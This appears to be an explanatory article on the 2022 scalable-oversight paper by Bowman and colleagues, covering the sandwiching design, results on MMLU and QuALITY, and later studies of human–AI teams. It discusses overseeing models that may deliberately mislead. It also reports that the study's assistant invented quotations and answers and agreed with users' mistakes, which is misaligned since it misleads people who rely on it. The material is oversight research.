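# "Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" (Bowman et al., 2022)

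## The sandwiching design: practising oversight on models that know more than their users

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which the AI company Anthropic released on 4 November 2022, is a research paper on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Its main result is that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard multiple-choice questions more accurately than either they or the assistant did alone. The experiment was a first, simplified trial of sandwiching, a research design that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021.

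The paper has 47 authors, nine of them core contributors. Samuel Bowman, Jeeyoon Hyun and colleagues mostly worked at Anthropic. Bowman led the project and wrote much of the text, and Hyun built the web interface. Three of the core contributors came from Surge AI, a data-labelling start-up that recruited and managed the participants. Another, Kamilė Lukošiūtė, was an independent researcher who later joined Anthropic. Most of the other authors built the models and infrastructure used in the experiment.

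### Why oversight is hard to test in advance

A common way of steering a large language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. The method depends on the raters' judgement. If a rater cannot tell a sound medical explanation from a plausible but wrong one, both earn the same reward, and over many rounds the training favours whatever looks right to raters.

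Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) using methods that keep working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. They cite a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others for the idea. They also have in mind models that know important things their supervisors don't, and models that deliberately mislead. They think any solution will very likely involve getting trustworthy information from an untrustworthy model.

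Researchers had proposed several oversight methods by 2022 but had tested few of them, partly because the methods are meant for general-purpose systems that outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills, and no such system existed yet. When a person can easily check a model's work, an elaborate oversight procedure is unnecessary, and testing it teaches researchers little about how well it would work on a more capable system.

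### Cotra's proposal

Cotra got around this by looking for tasks on which an existing model already had more knowledge than *some* people. Her leading example was medical advice from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was trained on far more medical research than any one clinician could read. It was also trained on outdated studies, debunked claims and a lot of amateur opinion from social media, and when someone described their symptoms, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. So it could probably give better advice than people were getting from it. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had.

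Cotra wanted to test models on what she called fuzzy tasks, where a human has to judge the output because no formula can. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but it would not be a suitable test case because the rules of the game supply a perfect training signal (win or lose) and nobody needs to judge its moves.

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching for near-term projects on scalable oversight. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, they might first train a model to code with demonstrations and feedback from professional programmers, then try to match that performance using only people who cannot code. She suggested the same method for long answers to questions in economics or physics, and for training a model to translate between English and French using only people who speak one language but not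 the other. The less capable group could use models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers. They could also split a problem among many people, or ask the model to explain its reasoning in simpler language.

Excluding experts from supervision puts the participants in roughly the position everyone would be in if models came to outperform the experts too, while there are still experts who can find the mistakes. As Cotra noted, this makes little commercial sense, because the experts are the best supervisors available.

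### Three roles and two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the sandwiching idea into a protocol with three fixed roles. The *non-expert participants* understand the task and try in good faith to do it, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to judge the model's attempts. The *model* has most or all of the necessary skill and knowledge, but does not reliably use it. The *expert evaluators* have everything needed to oversee the task, but serve only to measure the results.

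The design depends on the non-experts getting no help from experts, including anything experts have already written. In the medical example, non-clinicians would have to get appropriate advice from a language model without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. They might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently, with consistent and reasonable-sounding justifications. The authors suggest this as a first strategy to try and acknowledge that it might fail.

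The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting their prompts, their training data or whatever else the method allows until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts step in only after that, to compare the resulting model with one trained under their own careful supervision and judge whether the non-experts were right to be satisfied. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any method of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

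The non-experts therefore have to get good work out of the model and know when they have got it. High accuracy is not enough if they can't tell their good answers from their bad ones. In the long run, Bowman and colleagues want techniques that let people run the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, with no feedback from the outer loop, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. People could then do without the experts, as they would have to when overseeing a system better than the best experts.

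### What "capable" and "misaligned" mean here

The paper defines *capable* and *misaligned* narrowly. A model is *capable* of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention makes it perform well, such as fine-tuning (further training) on a moderate amount of high-quality task data, or putting a few worked examples into the prompt. The assumption is that such a small intervention could not have taught the model the subject, so the model must already have had the knowledge. A model is *misaligned* on the task if it is capable in this sense but still performs poorly when someone asks it to do the task without examples or special wording.

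Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of a set of tax questions correctly when asked outright, and 85 per cent after light fine-tuning on good answers. By these definitions, it is misaligned on tax questions. It may have been imitating a confused forum user or stumbling over the format of the question, so the result does not establish that it has hidden goals or is being deceptive. Researchers can measure misalignment in this sense quickly, but the measurement does not distinguish harmless clumsiness from the deliberate misleading that the authors worry about in future systems. A method that fixes the clumsiness may not work on a model that is trying to deceive.

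### Two relaxations

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the protocol in two ways for their experiment. They advise others to start the same way and apply the protocol more strictly once it is clearer which techniques are promising.

In the experiments, participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or look inside it, so the goal changed from producing a model that does the task well on its own to getting the best possible answers through conversation. This rules out many oversight strategies that might work. Bowman et al. argue that a success under these conditions is nearly as good as a success under the full protocol, because a human and model that together reliably give correct answers are already useful, and their answers could probably serve as training data later. That seems fair, but a failure is harder to interpret, since participants who fail using conversation alone might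 have done well with fine-tuning.

Bowman et al. also replaced the experts with an answer key. They used multiple-choice questions from an existing test set, so a computer could mark the participants' work. Without experts, however, the experiment has no upper reference point to show how well the model could have done under the best available supervision. An answer key also limits the choice of tasks to those with one agreed answer. This excludes advice, story-writing and research summaries, the kind of fuzzy tasks Cotra had picked out precisely because they have no agreed answer.

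### The methods waiting to be tested

The design is neutral about which oversight method the non-experts use. Bowman and colleagues list these candidates:

- **Plain interaction:** people question the model in ordinary conversation, probe it for inconsistencies and use their own judgement on the replies.
- **Debate:** a model argues both for and against a proposed answer, and a human judge decides.
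- **Market-making:** a single debater produces whatever arguments will most change the judge's mind, turn after turn.
- **Self-critique, amplification and recursive reward modelling:** people supervise a model with the help of a second model that raises criticisms, and supervise that second model in the same way.

The paper's experiment only had participants chat with the model, and did not test debate or market-making. Those two methods suit sandwiching because they reward the model, at least some of the time, for making the best case for a wrong answer. Even a normally helpful model then becomes a capable source of misleading arguments, so the non-experts face something closer to the problem sandwiching is meant to simulate.

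### Early objections

Cotra's proposal drew a good deal of criticism, much of it friendly, before anyone ran an experiment. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that any project that measured its success purely by human feedback was doomed, because it would select for work that looks good to people. He liked sandwiching because the experts provide an outside check. But he gave an 80 per cent chance that nobody would solve the problem in a way that carries over between domains without major conceptual progress. He also expected many readers to miss the requirement that made the problem interesting, namely that the experts, and any data from them, stay entirely out of training.

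Cotra agreed about the experts and said she should have stressed the point more, but she conceded less about the prediction. She said Wentworth might be right that the problem needs new concepts, but that trying to solve it could help produce them. So few people had tried, she said, that nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard.

Wentworth answered that people had been trying for centuries. When a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants, they usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a legal expert would write alone. He had seen the same thing happen with product designers and engineers, and with mortgage customers and well-meaning salesmen. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the owner could make up for this by studying the relevant law for a year. That is impractical in ordinary life, but many AI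 copies of the owner, each handling a small piece of the question, might do the equivalent. This works only if hard questions can be split into pieces that can be answered separately, which Cotra acknowledged was an assumption. Wentworth's examples show that goodwill and conversation are often not enough. They are weaker evidence about models, because a non-expert can question a model for hours, restart it at will and test it against itself, which nobody can do with a lawyer.

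The comments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI alignment, were warmer than Cotra had expected. Evan Hubinger feared that researchers would spend their time on product engineering, and would have preferred a direct effort to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that honesty projects tend to drift towards errors that people can spot for themselves, and Hubinger agreed that this was a good point. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it would be a useful test to build a system that does not fool easily fooled people, and have people who are harder to fool check whether the method worked. He added that the system must be too weak to fool the checkers as well, and that the researchers must not try too many times. The second condition applies directly to the outer loop, because a team that keeps revising its method until the experts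 approve may end up with one that passes by chance.

Yudkowsky's sharper criticism concerned what a success would prove. Cotra had reasoned that if a method worked in several domains, and for supervisors at several levels of ability, there was no particular reason for it to stop working once models slightly surpassed the best humans. Yudkowsky gave several reasons why it might. The model in the experiment would be too weak to predict human psychology in detail, would have been under only mild pressure to find answers that please, and would face the same kind of questions in testing as in training. A much more capable system might meet none of these conditions, and he wanted researchers to list such conditions whenever they reported a success. No sandwiching experiment can fully answer him, because each one needs someone who can grade the results and so has to take place below the level of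 capability at which the method would matter most. Bowman and colleagues accordingly claim only that success across many tasks would suggest that a technique is up to the job "at least in some important ways".

One follow-up to Cotra's proposal set four requirements for a good project: a trustworthy measure of success, a model that can outperform its supervisors, room for improvement over simple methods, and a plan for achieving that improvement. Its example was a model that answers questions about a research paper after reading all of it, while its supervisors see only the abstract. Anyone can act as the non-expert in this set-up, and the same people can supply the correct answers later by reading the whole paper. Bowman and colleagues used a similar set-up in one of their two tasks, giving participants five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words. Another commenter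 doubted this shortcut, because people who lack only time or text already have the concepts they need to recognise a right answer, while scalable oversight will eventually have to work for people who could not follow the subject even after years of study.

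## The experiment on MMLU and QuALITY: set-up and results

Bowman and colleagues needed tasks that people do badly alone and better with a model's help. They used two existing sets of four-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. People struggle with MMLU because they lack the knowledge, and with QuALITY because they lack the time.

### The two question sets

MMLU is a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, made up of exam questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, which students collected from free online sources. One question in the experiment concerned a widower who sells farmland under a deed that restricts how later owners may subdivide it, and participants had to identify the type of legal provision (a negative covenant).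 Bowman and colleagues expected the model to have learned much of the knowledge such questions require but to be poor at combining it, which would leave participants something to contribute.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), a New York University group that included Bowman, built QuALITY to test reading comprehension with texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly old science fiction stories. They hired people to read each text in full and write questions about it, and paid a bonus for questions that readers could answer with unlimited time but that most people got wrong with 45 seconds to search the text. About half of the finished questions met that standard. An educated reader can answer nearly all the questions after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Participants in the experiment had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

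### Participants, model and interface

Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task. The five people on each task all answered the same 100 questions with the model's help, and then a different 100 without it. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers, but Bowman and colleagues thought they all made a serious effort. Each sent several pages of comments. The authors chose to have a few people work carefully rather than collect a lot of answers. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) later collected 7,336 conversations for *ChatBench* in which people answered MMLU questions with a chatbot.

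The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Anthropic trained it with RLHF to be helpful but left out the harmlessness training its assistants usually received.

Participants saw a chat window next to a panel with the question, the four choices and a confidence scale with levels of 25 (a pure guess), 42, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. The model did not receive the question unless the participant typed it in. On QuALITY, the conversation opened with the full story, and the interface submitted the participant's selected answer when the five minutes ran out.

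A reset button wiped the conversation from the model's context but left it on the participant's screen. The instructions explained that this was useful because the assistant strongly tended to stay consistent with what it had already written, so one mistake could affect everything that followed. Conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets on MMLU, compared with 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets on QuALITY, where participants had limited time.

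The QuALITY instructions also told participants that the model would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if they simply asked it for the answers, and that the researchers wanted to see whether participants could reach 80 or 90 per cent. The instructions encouraged them to experiment, for instance by asking the model for quotations from the story or for the best arguments for and against each choice.

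After each question the interface revealed the correct answer. This broke the rule against expert help, since an answer key is expert knowledge. Bowman and colleagues did it so that participants could see which ways of questioning the model worked and would try more of them. They thought the questions too varied for the answers to teach anyone much about later ones. They also ran the assisted questions first, so that anything participants did learn would help their unaided scores and make the model look less useful. (Tiredness or boredom in the second hundred would have the opposite effect.)

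### What they compared

In the unaided condition, participants used the same interface with the chat disconnected, and could not search the web. Bowman and colleagues compared both sets of human answers with three ways of running the model alone:

- **Zero-shot:** the model receives the question and the four choices, with no examples, and its answer is whichever letter it rates most likely.
- **Five-shot:** five other questions with their correct answers come first. The authors could do this only on MMLU, because several QuALITY stories would not fit into the model's context window.
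- **Best-of-20 chain of thought:** the model writes out step-by-step reasoning 20 times. A second model, trained to predict which outputs people prefer, picks the best attempt, and the first model answers on the basis of that. On MMLU the five worked examples come first here too.

The worked examples give the model some expert answers, but the authors thought the comparison was still worth making because their participants also saw correct answers. The authors ran the model on the full validation sets (1,540 questions for MMLU and 2,086 for QuALITY), so its scores are much more precise than the human ones.

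### Results

In the table below, accuracy is the percentage of correct answers. Calibration error measures how far people's confidence was from their accuracy, and lower is better. The "Pooled" rows show results from combining four participants' answers by weighted vote.

| Condition | MMLU accuracy | QuALITY accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 | 6 | 17 |
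| Unaided people, pooled | 66.0 | 50.0 | 10 | 15 |
| Model, zero-shot | 57.2 | 59.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Model, five-shot | 61.9 | – | 4 | – |
| Model, best-of-20 chain of thought | 65.6 | 66.9 | 16 | 17 |
| Person with model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 | 12 | 7 |
| People with model, pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 | 18 | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 | – | – |

The paper's summary reports that people assisted by the model beat the model alone by about 10 points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The 10-point figure compares the average assisted individual with the model, 75.4 against 65.6 on MMLU and 76.8 against 66.9 on QuALITY. The 36-point figure compares pooled votes on QuALITY, which scored 86.0 with the model's help and 50.0 without it. Having the model raised the average individual's score by 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU, and raised the pooled vote on MMLU by 12.

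The expert figures are rough. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated about 90 per cent for MMLU from 95th-percentile scores on the real exams, and made an educated guess where they had no such scores. The 93.5 per cent for QuALITY is the accuracy of the majority vote of three ordinary readers with no time limit, which Pang and colleagues measured on 367 questions.

### How the vote works

The pooled scores come from a vote that gives confident participants more weight. A participant who chooses B with 60 per cent confidence counts as giving B a probability of 0.60 and each of the other three answers a third of the remainder, about 0.13. For each answer, Bowman and colleagues multiply the probabilities from all four participants, and the answer with the highest product wins. They count "100 per cent" as 99, because otherwise a participant who was completely certain would reduce the product for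 every other answer to zero.

Suppose one person is 99 per cent sure of A, and the other three choose B at 42 per cent. The product for A is 0.99 × 0.193 × 0.193 × 0.193, or about 0.007. For B it is 0.0033 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.0002, so A wins even though three of the four people chose B. A still wins if those three raise their confidence to 60 per cent. At 80 per cent, A falls to about 0.0003, B rises to 0.0017, and B wins. Someone who guesses at 25 per cent has no influence. The rule works well if confident people tend to be right.

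### Did people know when they were right?

The confidence ratings were meant to show whether participants could recognise their good answers. To compute the calibration error, the authors group answers by confidence level, take the gap between each level and the percentage of its answers that were right, and average the gaps. If people were right on 70 per cent of the answers they marked 80 per cent, the gap for that level is 10 points. Every level counts equally, however few answers it contains, so the measure is noisy with only 100 questions.

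Access to the model raised people's average confidence from 54 to 80 per cent on MMLU and from 38 to 75 per cent on QuALITY. Comparing these averages with accuracy shows whether people were over- or underconfident, which the calibration error does not. On QuALITY, unaided people were underconfident by about 10 points, and with the model their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. On MMLU, they went from slightly underconfident to about five points overconfident, and their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12.

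The pooled answers were worse in this respect. On MMLU, 84 of the 100 reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those were right. On QuALITY, 89 reached the maximum and 88 per cent of those were right. Accepting only these answers would have raised accuracy from 78 to 81 per cent on MMLU and from 86 to 88 per cent on QuALITY, so filtering by confidence would have done little to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. This is partly because the voting rule multiplies the probabilities given by the four people, which treats these people as independent sources. But all four consulted the same model and could be misled by the same false claim. If the products are rescaled to add up to one, four people who each choose the same answer at only 60 per cent produce a pooled confidence above 99 per cent.

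Bowman and colleagues expected that training people in calibration would have helped. They also concluded that the results were not strong enough to justify using the method where mistakes have serious consequences, because participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible falsehoods that they could not check.

### Was the model really above the participants?

The model clearly did better than unaided people on QuALITY, where its best result was 67 per cent and they scored about 50, whether or not their votes were pooled. Its advantage is much less clear on MMLU. The average unaided participant scored 57.2 per cent, exactly the same as the model when asked outright. Pooling the unaided participants' votes gave 66.0 per cent, about the same as the model's best result (65.6), so as a group the non-experts were as good at the exam questions as the model that was supposed to know more than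 they did.

They were also far better than the typical crowd worker. Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to give MMLU questions to human participants, but Hendrycks and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 34.5 per cent for non-specialists on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The gap between people at that level and the model would have been far larger.

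It is also unclear how far the model was misaligned in the paper's sense of being able to do much better than it did when simply asked. Giving it five worked examples raised its MMLU score by less than five points. Bowman and colleagues concede that their prompting conditions are weak evidence of misalignment, and instead infer it from how much better people did with the model than the model did alone. That inference holds only if the extra correct answers came from the model rather than from the participants themselves.

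### The two participants who did too well

The human scores in the table come from four people per task, because the authors dropped one participant from each group. Without help, one of the two scored 84 per cent on MMLU and the other scored 89 per cent on QuALITY, both well above the model's best scores. The authors could not entirely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two led them to think that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They dropped both because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who lack something the model can supply.

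The reasoning for excluding these two participants is sound, but leaving them out lowers the average unaided score. With them included, it would have been about 63 per cent on MMLU and 57 on QuALITY, instead of 57 and 49. The paper does not give their assisted scores, so the effect on the gain is unknown. Bowman and colleagues call this a real but unavoidable selection effect, and note that it makes it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help. It seems avoidable in later experiments, because a short unaided test on other questions would identify such people before they enter the study.

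### How much could be chance?

The paper gives no error bars for these scores, but they can be calculated with the standard formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). If *p* is the share of correct answers on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is roughly how far the score would typically move with another random draw of questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is between 3.5 and 5 points for the pooled human scores. The standard error of the difference between two scores on separate sets of questions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

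The figures that follow are calculations from the published scores and do not appear in the paper:

- The pooled gain on QuALITY, from 50 to 86, is about six standard errors. The choice of questions cannot plausibly explain it.
- The pooled gain on MMLU, from 66 to 78, is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.
- The lead of the average assisted person over the best model result, about 10 points on each task, is between two and four standard errors. The range is wide because four people answering the same 100 questions provide more information than 100 answers but less than 400 independent ones.

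Comparing assisted and unassisted answers to the same questions would have been more precise, as Miller recommends, but participants could not answer a question unaided after seeing its answer. With more participants, half could have answered each set of questions with the model and half without it.

None of this accounts for differences between people. Four participants per task is a very small sample, and the two the authors dropped show how much individuals can vary. All the remaining participants scored above 71 per cent with the model, which is somewhat reassuring because it means the result didn't depend on one strong participant.

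### Answer keys and familiar questions

Revealing the answers does not seem to have inflated the scores much. Between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants improved, and the average improvement was 0.7 per cent. This comparison would not detect anything they learned in the first dozen questions, such as which kinds of reply to distrust. Bowman et al. were more worried that feedback removed one of the hardest parts of real oversight, which is judging without an answer key when a method is reliable enough to use. They planned to have participants in later studies practise on a different task instead.

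They also cautioned that multiple-choice questions like these are fairly common on the web, so the model had to some extent been trained on the task people were using it for. They expected oversight to matter most on tasks less similar to a model's training. The concern is greater for MMLU, whose questions came from free online sources, so some of them may have been in the model's training data along with their answers. Many of the QuALITY stories had also been online for years, but the questions about them were only about a year old when the paper came out.

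## Why people with the model did better than the model alone

People with access to the model scored about ten points higher than the model did alone under its best prompting. They may have learned to question it well, or they may simply have combined their own knowledge with the model's. Skill at questioning could still be useful with a much stronger model, but people's own knowledge will add less because the model will already have more of it.

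### How participants questioned the assistant

Drawing on transcripts and participants' notes, Bowman and colleagues emphasize how participants questioned the assistant. On MMLU, participants came to trust the assistant's individual facts but not its long chains of reasoning, and they trusted its arithmetic least. They found it helpful to ask for definitions and background facts before asking about the question as a whole. One participant wrote that this kept them from being "primed into believing false answers". They also turned each of the four answer options into a true-or-false question and reset the conversation after each one.

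When a participant pointed out a mistake, the assistant usually accepted the correction and remained useful. But it also went along with participants' misunderstandings, so its agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

On QuALITY, participants asked the assistant for quotations and checked them against the story. Even a paraphrase often contained a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for. After confirming a fact, they built it into the next question, for example by asking why a character was not at the party instead of whether the character was there. The assistant was less helpful with interpretive questions, such as what a story's message was, and tended to make things up when asked them.

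The instructions had already suggested resets and quotations, so participants did not discover all of this themselves. Still, Bowman and colleagues thought that fairly simple questioning led the model to argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer on its own, and that researchers might be able to automate this questioning.

### Three dialogues

One participant used several of these techniques on the question about the widower's farmland. The participant first pasted in the story without the four options, and the assistant called the condition in the deed a restrictive covenant, which was not one of the options. After a reset, the participant asked it to define three of the options, then asked which of them would cover a limit on lot sizes. The assistant chose the negative covenant. The participant checked what an easement was, reset again and pasted in the story with all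 four options. The assistant gave the same answer, which was correct.

The definitions let the participant see why the answer fitted. But the assistant also answered correctly in the last conversation, which started from scratch, so the earlier questions may have added more to the participant's confidence than to the answer's accuracy.

In one QuALITY dialogue, the participant had to work around the assistant's mistakes. The question was what Dennis, a space patrolman, had lost besides money by spending a night in the "Jovian Chamber". The assistant replied that the night had distracted him from his duties and let a pirate escape, but the passage it quoted in support was about a letter from his girlfriend and did not mention a pirate. The participant then asked about details in the other options, including whether Dennis ever gets mugged. The assistant said yes but described a space battle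 with no mugging. The participant still chose the right option, in which Dennis misses a call-out, is disciplined and loses his girlfriend.

Questioning the assistant failed on an MMLU question about which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant tested two of the options as true-or-false statements, with a reset in between. The assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership, answering that the democratic group had been the most productive. It then rejected authoritarian leadership in favour of a "participative" style. The participant wrongly chose "democratic".

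The right answer was authoritarian leadership, but both replies rejected it. The first put it in the middle and the second put it last, and that inconsistency was a warning sign. Checking for consistency shows people when a model's answers change, but it makes them more confident in an error that the model repeats.

### A second look at the transcripts

A handful of dialogues cannot show how often questioning made the difference. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, analysed the full set, together with transcripts from an otherwise unpublished replication in which Bowman and colleagues had used a stronger model. A longer version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the average number of messages that participants sent before right and wrong answers:

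| Data | Before right answers | Before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On MMLU, participants did best on the questions they answered without sending a message. Each extra turn was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of a right answer in the original data and 15 per cent lower odds in the replication. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also more likely to be wrong. On QuALITY, there was no significant pattern in either dataset.

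Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the MMLU participants' gain may have come from a much simpler strategy of answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This *deference strategy* can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never catches the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues think it would not have worked on QuALITY, where participants had no time to read the story.

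The correlation is weak evidence against questioning, however. People send the model more messages when a question is hard, and they also get hard questions wrong more often. Long conversations could have improved accuracy on every hard question and still have been associated with more errors overall. To find out whether questioning helps, researchers would have to vary the amount of it at random, for example by allowing some participants only one message.

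There are also statistical reasons for some caution. The tests treat the 399 answers as independent, although they came from four people working on the same 100 questions. In the original data, the result for resets was barely significant (p = 0.039), and the number of separate conversations made no significant difference. The link between turns and errors is much stronger in the replication.

### What deference alone could achieve

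A rough calculation, which is illustrative and does not come from either paper, shows how far deference could go. Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the MMLU answers and guesses the rest among four options. Their unaided accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Setting this equal to the observed 57.2 per cent gives *k* ≈ 0.43, so the person knows about 43 per cent of the answers.

If the person accepts the model's answer on the other 57 per cent of questions, and the model is right 57.2 per cent of the time, accuracy becomes 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76 per cent. Participants scored 75.4 per cent. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same person would score about 97 per cent. That is only two points more than the model alone, so the person contributes less despite knowing as much as before.

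The close match with 75.4 should not be taken too seriously, because the calculation makes two generous assumptions. The first is that people know exactly which questions they can answer correctly. The second is that the model does equally well on those questions and on the others, whereas questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. If the model were right on 70 per cent of the questions the person knows, it would be right on only about 48 per cent of the others, and deferring to it on those others would produce 70 per cent overall. Something else, such as good questioning, would have to explain the remaining five points.

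The same calculation gives about 72 per cent on QuALITY, while participants scored 76.8. Unaided people got nearly half of those questions right in five minutes, so they had some knowledge to combine with the model's. But they gained it by spending the five minutes searching the story, and with the model they had to divide that time between searching and chatting. Deference is therefore a less convincing explanation for QuALITY than for MMLU.

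### Two experiments where people knew little

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments on questions that participants probably couldn't answer on their own. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an artificial language), and each had two possible answers.

For the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, exactly three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when asked directly. They taught the participants techniques from the 2022 study, including asking the model true-or-false questions and resetting the conversation. Participants gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half also saw arguments that the model had written for each side.

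Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation, barely better than chance. Afterwards, those who had only chatted were right 69 per cent of the time, significantly below the model's 75 per cent. Those who had also seen the arguments reached 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong.

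Some of the questioning worked. In 72 cases participants ended up with the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. But participants' overall accuracy was 71 per cent, so they must also have missed roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, which more than cancelled out the 72 they gained.

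Recchia and colleagues also tested whether a model could use the participants' methods. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's dialogue and told it to imitate the strategy on 72 new questions, where its normal accuracy was 75 per cent. No participant's dialogues raised accuracy by the target of ten points, though one participant's raised it to 84.9 per cent. That participant had unusually long conversations, which may have helped mainly by giving the model more room to reconsider. Luck was also bound to contribute to the best result, because there were 192 participants to choose from.

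Participants in the second experiment had much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. This group scored 73 per cent and the other group 74, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 75 per cent.

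After their research, participants became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. If they had weighed the evidence well, their confidence in wrong answers should on average have fallen. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant concluded that the AI must be right because nothing they had found specifically disputed it. Participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they showed some discernment. The model got only 12 of the 48 questions wrong, so a few especially misleading ones could have affected the average.

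Ten more people did the research without seeing the model's answers and also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50 and 58. The group is too small to show that people do better without the model, but it suggests that most participants gained little from seeing its answers.

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods on two-choice questions, and they write that the lack of improvement is weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Participants in the first experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. In the second, experts reviewed the research questions for the twelve wrong answers and judged only 39 per cent of those questions likely to point a non-expert in the right direction. They also accept that better methods or expert judges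 might be less prone to confirmation bias. They recommend that future studies compare any oversight method with open consultancy, which simply shows people the answer the model prefers.

The experiments do not directly test whether deference explains the 2022 result. Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which deference would help people very little. Someone who knows a tenth of the answers and defers on the rest would beat a model that is right 75 per cent of the time by less than three points. If deference explains the 2022 result, people should fail to beat the model on these questions, as they did, but other differences between the studies could also have caused this. The 2022 participants each answered 100 questions with the model and saw the correct answer after each one, so they had far more chance to learn when to trust it than people who answered four.

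### How other human–AI teams perform

Experiments outside AI safety usually find that teams of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

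Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. People identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73, and the two together with 90. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73, and the two together 69. The hotel figures are almost the same as those from Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

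Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but generative AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. The authors' checks of the agents' work were also small.

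Given this, the 2022 result on MMLU is not very surprising, because people and the model were equally accurate on their own and probably knew different things. QuALITY is the exception, because the model was clearly more accurate than unaided people, yet people working with it did better still. This is probably because participants had the story in front of them, so they could use the model to find a passage and then judge its meaning themselves. Someone who knows nothing about Lewin's experiment cannot check the model's answer in this way. The explanation fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that such comparisons do not establish causes.

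### Is beating the model evidence about stronger models?

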